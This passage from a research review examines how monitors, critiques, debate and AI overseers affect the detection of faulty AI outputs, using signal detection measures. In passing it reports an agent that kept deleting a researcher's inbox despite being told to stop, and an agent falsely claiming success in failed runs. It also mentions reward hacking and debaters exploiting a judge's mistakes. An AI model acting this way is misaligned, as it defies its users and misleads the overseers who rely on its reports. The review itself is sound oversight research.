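Feasibility requires a suitable intervention that works in time. Yan cites a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to. The researcher had noticed the fault, so a better alert would have helped only if it had come before the first deletion.

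An alert that doesn't help reviewers judge individual outputs may still be useful to others. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who review outputs as they appear from developers who watch a system's behaviour over longer periods and from staff who enforce regulations. Even if a monitor is too unreliable for judging single answers, developers could use it to notice that the share of suspicious answers had doubled since an update.

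### Monitors without reviewers

Researchers usually test monitors for AI agents without human reviewers. *CURA* (2026) describes an alarm that monitors an agent's behaviour as it uses a computer. Such an alarm is worth having because the agent claimed to have completed the task in 64 of the 71 runs it failed. The alarm has a guaranteed limit on false alarms and typically warns 31 steps ahead. These figures describe the alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate, but they don't show what a person would do after an alert or after a long period without one.

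Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor and human reviewers separately. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, it reduced the share of attacks on one agent that had an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0%. In the approval experiment, reviewers saw statements about consequences. The researchers assumed these statements were correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether reviewers would notice if the monitor had missed an earlier step or traced a file to the wrong source.

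None of these experiments showed reviewers an independent monitor's score for each output and then measured both d′ and c. Benk and Miller measured both, but tested recommendations about a puzzle. Villavicencio and colleagues showed scores, but the scores came from the model that wrote the answers. Yan used another model to filter actions, but users saw neither its score nor its verdict. So a company that shows its reviewers a monitor's scores cannot predict from published results whether they will catch more faults by judging better or only by rejecting more outputs.

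## Do critiques add discrimination, and do AI overseers shift their thresholds too?

Reviewers sometimes have to judge work they couldn't judge well alone, such as a long proof or a program that uses an unfamiliar library. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways AI can help people supervise systems that are better than them at a task. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean checking large numbers of outputs. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production, so the evidence comes from experiments.

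A written critique, unlike a flag, gives the reviewer a particular fault to look for. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) mentions an early experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw critiques written by a model. But that figure counts only flaws found, and people who see critiques may also object to more things that are fine.

### OpenAI's bug-finding critic

In the best-known experiment on critiques, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise Python code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers so that the faults would be known. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and were asked to check that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Contractors from the same pool, who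 had a median of five years' Python experience, also reviewed code, usually spending about 50 minutes on each answer.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, but their reviews were not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's.

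The critics also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than people did, and the teams fell in between. Compared with people working alone, the teams found more real problems but also reported more false ones, a pattern that a lower threshold for reporting problems could also produce. The code in these tests had known bugs, so the results can't show how often a critique would lead someone to reject sound code.

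There is better evidence that the contractors improved on the critic. McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT write longer or shorter critiques, and the longer ones found more real problems but also invented more. Plotting this tradeoff gives a curve much like an ROC curve. The teams did better than any point on the curve, because they invented fewer problems than an equally comprehensive critic. The contractors often deleted comments, and apparently chose which ones to delete well enough to improve on the critic's tradeoff.

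Another experiment in the paper tested whether critiques help people discriminate. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed. General suspicion doesn't help here, because the reviewer must accept one solution and reject the other. Critiques didn't significantly improve the contractors' accuracy. McAleese and colleagues explain that the critic couldn't spot the bugs in such hard problems, so the result shows only that a weak critic doesn't help. Current models are much better at finding bugs.

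CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, reviewers who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Reviewers without critiques rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. Without an answer key, it is unclear why the rates differed. The critic may have picked out worse answers or shown reviewers real problems they would have missed, but reviewers may also have accepted some unfounded complaints.

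### Evidence, verdicts and debates

Critiques combine evidence with a conclusion, and the two can affect reviewers differently. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effects of each separately by asking people to check the accuracy of sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. Leaving those sentences to a majority vote of people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

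Jain and colleagues then tried nine forms of AI help on the difficult sentences. The best one showed people the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had gathered, without its reasoning or verdict. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the verdict was right, and did no detectable harm where it was wrong (61.5% without help, 64.0% with it). Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it where the verdict was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who get a persuasive explanation may simply defer to it.

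Showing people evidence without a verdict probably improved their judgement, but the published figures don't prove it. They are broken down by whether the AI was right, not by whether the sentence was true. If most of the difficult sentences were false, extra suspicion alone could have raised accuracy. In a later round, when people had more practice, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

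Debate is another form of help, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI judges between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, assigned to argue for the true statement half of the time, left accuracy almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

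General suspicion can't explain the gain, because everyone had to choose one of the two statements. But people started below 50%, so the average would have risen even if they had answered at random the second time. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, which gives the final figure a margin of error of about ten points. The debates helped people abandon mistaken beliefs, but we can't be sure that people then did better than guessing.

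*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar advantage for debate on claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser that was right half the time. Most real AI advisers are right more often than that, so it is harder to be more accurate than someone who simply follows one.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four hard questions each and let them consult a model that was right about three of the four. People who first read the model's arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's answer and were more often right when it was wrong. But their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly better than the 69% for people who hadn't read both arguments. Accepting all the model's answers would have given 75%.

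In the second experiment, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions. Some received a model-written list of points to check. People with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. So a critique that tells people what to check isn't enough if they can't check it well.

### Reviewing only what a monitor flags

Many companies will want people to review only the outputs that a monitor flags, because there are too many outputs to read them all. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty, and a monitor flags 90% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones. The reviewer sees 90 faulty outputs and 990 sound ones. With a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion, the reviewer rejects about 70 of the faulty outputs and 224 of the sound ones.

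The table compares this result with those for three other reviewers. The first is more suspicious, with a criterion of −0.5. The second is better at telling good outputs from bad, with a d′ of 2, perhaps because of good critiques. The third matches the original reviewer but tends to make the same mistakes as the monitor, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors.

| Reviewer | Faulty outputs rejected, of 90 | Sound outputs rejected, of 990 | Share of rejections that are right |
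|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 224 | 24% |
| More suspicious | 80 | 397 | 17% |
| Sharper | 76 | 157 | 33% |
| Shares the monitor's mistakes | 73 | 549 | 12% |

More suspicious reviewers catch 11 more faults but reject 173 more sound outputs, or about 16 for each extra fault caught. The added suspicion is worthwhile only if missing a fault is more than about 16 times as harmful as rejecting a sound output. None of these reviewers can catch the ten faults that the monitor missed, because they never see those outputs.

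When the monitor and the reviewer make the same mistakes, the number of false rejections more than doubles. Sound outputs that the monitor wrongly flags tend to look wrong to the reviewer too, so the reviewer's d′ among flagged outputs falls from 1.5 to about 0.7. Critiques could create this problem even when the reviewer and the monitor start out with different weaknesses, because persuasive explanations of false alarms can lead the reviewer to make the monitor's mistakes.

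The original reviewer adds less than the table suggests. If the monitor's curves are equally wide, the company could skip human review, make the monitor's threshold stricter and reject everything it flags. This would catch 71 faults with the same 224 false rejections. The reviewer doesn't improve on this because a plain flag doesn't show how strong the monitor's evidence was. A reviewer who saw the monitor's score and weighted it perfectly could catch more than 80 faults with the same number of false rejections, if the reviewer's and monitor's errors were independent.

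A company could also change which outputs people see. Jain and colleagues sent people the sentences the AI was least sure about, whichever way it leaned. If the monitor did the same, reviewers would see faults it had narrowly failed to flag and skip the cases it can reliably decide by itself.

### When verdicts become training data

False rejections do more damage when a company trains its model on reviewers' verdicts. ChatGPT and many other models learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. If a reviewer rejects a good answer, the model learns to avoid answers like it.

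In the two-stage example, the original reviewer rejects 294 outputs, but 224 of them are sound, so three quarters of the examples labelled "bad" are mislabelled. The share is 83% for the more suspicious reviewer and 88% for the one who shares the monitor's mistakes. Only 30 of the 9,706 accepted outputs are faulty. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would see that about 97% of the labels are right and might not notice that most of the rejections are wrong.

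Random mistakes partly cancel out in a large dataset, but the model learns consistent ones as a pattern. If the monitor and the reviewer both distrust unusual solutions, for example, the model will learn to avoid them even when they are correct. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics could introduce new biases of this kind and make training worse. They didn't train a model on ratings made with a critic's help, because of the cost. Independently rechecking the 294 rejections would remove many of the wrong labels and take far less work than reading all 10,000 outputs.

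Models can also learn to exploit an overseer's weaknesses during training. Carro and colleagues mention an experiment in which debate training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve.

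### Asking an AI reviewer to explain itself

Companies increasingly use AI models instead of people as reviewers, and these models can also become stricter without becoming better judges. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met a written requirement. Under one prompt, the models had to give only a verdict. Under a fuller prompt, they had to give a verdict first, then explain any rejection and propose a fix. The table shows results for three models on one set of 164 correct and 164 buggy programs. The other two caught nearly all the bugs, which makes d′ hard to measure.

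| Model and prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, verdict only | 91% | 26% | 2.03 | −0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, explain and fix | 95% | 34% | 2.01 | −0.59 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, verdict only | 93% | 36% | 1.86 | −0.57 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, explain and fix | 95% | 49% | 1.69 | −0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verdict only | 83% | 57% | 0.77 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explain and fix | 94% | 84% | 0.55 | −1.27 |

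The fuller prompt lowered the criterion of all three models but didn't improve discrimination in any of them. Gemini's d′ hardly changed, as we would expect from a pure shift in criterion. In Jin and Chen's largest category of false rejections, 48% of the total, the rejection rested on a broad claim that the program's logic was wrong, often without an input on which it would fail.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models. The models caught about 99% of buggy programs with either prompt. The fuller prompt raised false rejections from 10.6% to 16.0%, a smaller increase than Jin and Chen had found. But some of the rejections counted as false were correct. Farrag found that one benchmark's tests had never run, and that 79 programs that had passed a first audit of the labels were defective. With corrected labels,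 false rejections rose only from 3.7% to 5.9%.

A reviewer can therefore seem too suspicious because the answer key is wrong. The problem will probably grow as AI reviewers find faults the people who wrote the key missed. In 29 of 39 cases where Farrag confirmed a new defect, a model that rejected the program had named the defect.

Explanations and fixes could still help the person who receives them. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93% of their fixes passed the tests. But 29% of the fixes they proposed for programs with no known defect failed the tests or didn't run, so a system that applied every fix automatically would turn some false rejections into new bugs.

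Farrag also showed the models what happened when the program ran on examples from the written requirement. False rejections fell by 1.5 percentage points and missed bugs by 0.5, so discrimination improved slightly. With the corrected labels, however, false rejections fell by only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance.

### Five AI overseers and a record of careful work

AI agents often present an answer with an account of how they reached it. A second AI reviewing the answer might trust it too much if the account claims careful checking. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*.

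The study's 19 tasks were built from real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wanted a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The overseer saw several candidates, excerpts from reviews, and an assistant's recommendation. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or failed exactly one. When it failed one, the screen always showed a review that revealed the problem.

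Chen and colleagues varied the assistant's account of its work, which they call a procedural trace. Some recommendations had no trace, and others had a four-step summary or a longer walkthrough of each requirement. In the most elaborate version, the assistant also claimed to have rechecked one requirement. When the recommendation was faulty, this was the requirement the restaurant didn't meet. The traces came from templates, so they weren't evidence that the assistant had really checked anything. In half the trials, each review excerpt was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described.

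Five models judged every combination three times, giving 4,551 usable judgements. Across labelled and unlabelled trials, they rejected 99.3% of faulty recommendations when there was no trace and 100% with the most elaborate one. In 98% of these correct rejections, the model named the requirement the restaurant failed to meet. But the traces made some models reject sound recommendations far more often. The table gives false-alarm rates for the three most affected models.

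| Overseer | No labels, no trace | No labels, most elaborate trace | Labels, no trace | Labels, most elaborate trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two overseers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed less. Without labels, their false-alarm rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, increases that could be due to chance. Across all five models, each step towards a more elaborate trace multiplied the odds of a false rejection by 1.44 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.63).

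Labeling the review excerpts reduced false rejections, but they still rose as traces became more elaborate. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons given for false rejections were that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. That reason disappeared once the excerpts were labeled. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the overseer treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

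The overseers' confidence didn't always help identify their mistakes. Qwen's reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a sound recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was almost 16 points lower when it was wrong, so a company could have a person check Gemma's least confident rejections.

### Was it only the criterion that moved?

Chen and colleagues conclude that elaborate traces shift the criterion (c) and leave discrimination (d′) intact. Their pooled figures seem to support this, since d′ was 2.42 with no trace and 2.68 with the most elaborate one, while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. But hit rates so close to 100% make the estimates of d′ imprecise.

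Chen and colleagues used the log-linear correction for perfect scores. Each model judged 57 faulty recommendations in each condition, and the correction turns 57 hits out of 57 into 99.1%, however easy the faults were to spot. The published values of c imply that Qwen flagged all 57 both with no trace and with the most elaborate one. Its corrected hit rate was therefore the same in both conditions, and its corrected d′ fell from about 2.2 to 0.7 because its false alarms rose. This fall doesn't show in the pooled d′, partly because a perfect score on 285 judgements gives a higher corrected hit rate than a perfect score on 57.

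These results fit two explanations. Qwen's criterion may have moved while its d′ stayed at 2.2, in which case its hit rate would have risen above 99.99%, too close to 100% to tell apart with 57 judgements. Or Qwen may have become a worse judge because sound recommendations started to look more faulty, which would bring the two curves closer together. Under either explanation, elaborate traces led to many more false rejections with almost no gain in faults caught, because Qwen was already catching almost all of them.

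It is also hard to tell whether the labels improved discrimination or only made overseers less suspicious, because either change would lead them to reject fewer sound recommendations while still catching nearly every fault. The labels supplied a fact that many overseers had said they needed, which makes better discrimination more likely.

Jin and Chen's results are more informative about the criterion, because several of their models missed enough bugs to leave room for improvement. The results support a shift in criterion for Gemini, but the reviewer was writing its own explanations, not reading another system's trace. Subtler faults would test traces better and might also show a benefit that Chen and colleagues couldn't have detected. An elaborate trace could help an overseer find a fault it would otherwise miss, or lead it to overlook one.

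### Why people may respond differently

All the overseers in Chen and colleagues' experiment were AIs, and there are reasons to expect different results from people. The AI overseers had a short set of reviews to read and started each task afresh, whereas people skim, get tired and remember how often earlier alarms were false. A long trace may also reassure someone who has no time to check it, as green ticks seem to have reassured users in the experiment on displays of agents' actions.

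Carro and colleagues found that debates made people more accurate but had mixed effects on AI judges. When the prompt planted no beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of the difference between people and models could reflect their starting points, since the models usually knew more about the topics.

Models also differ, as the contrast between Qwen and the two Claude models shows. A company that switches to a different AI overseer may therefore reject more or less sound work, even if both models catch the same faults.
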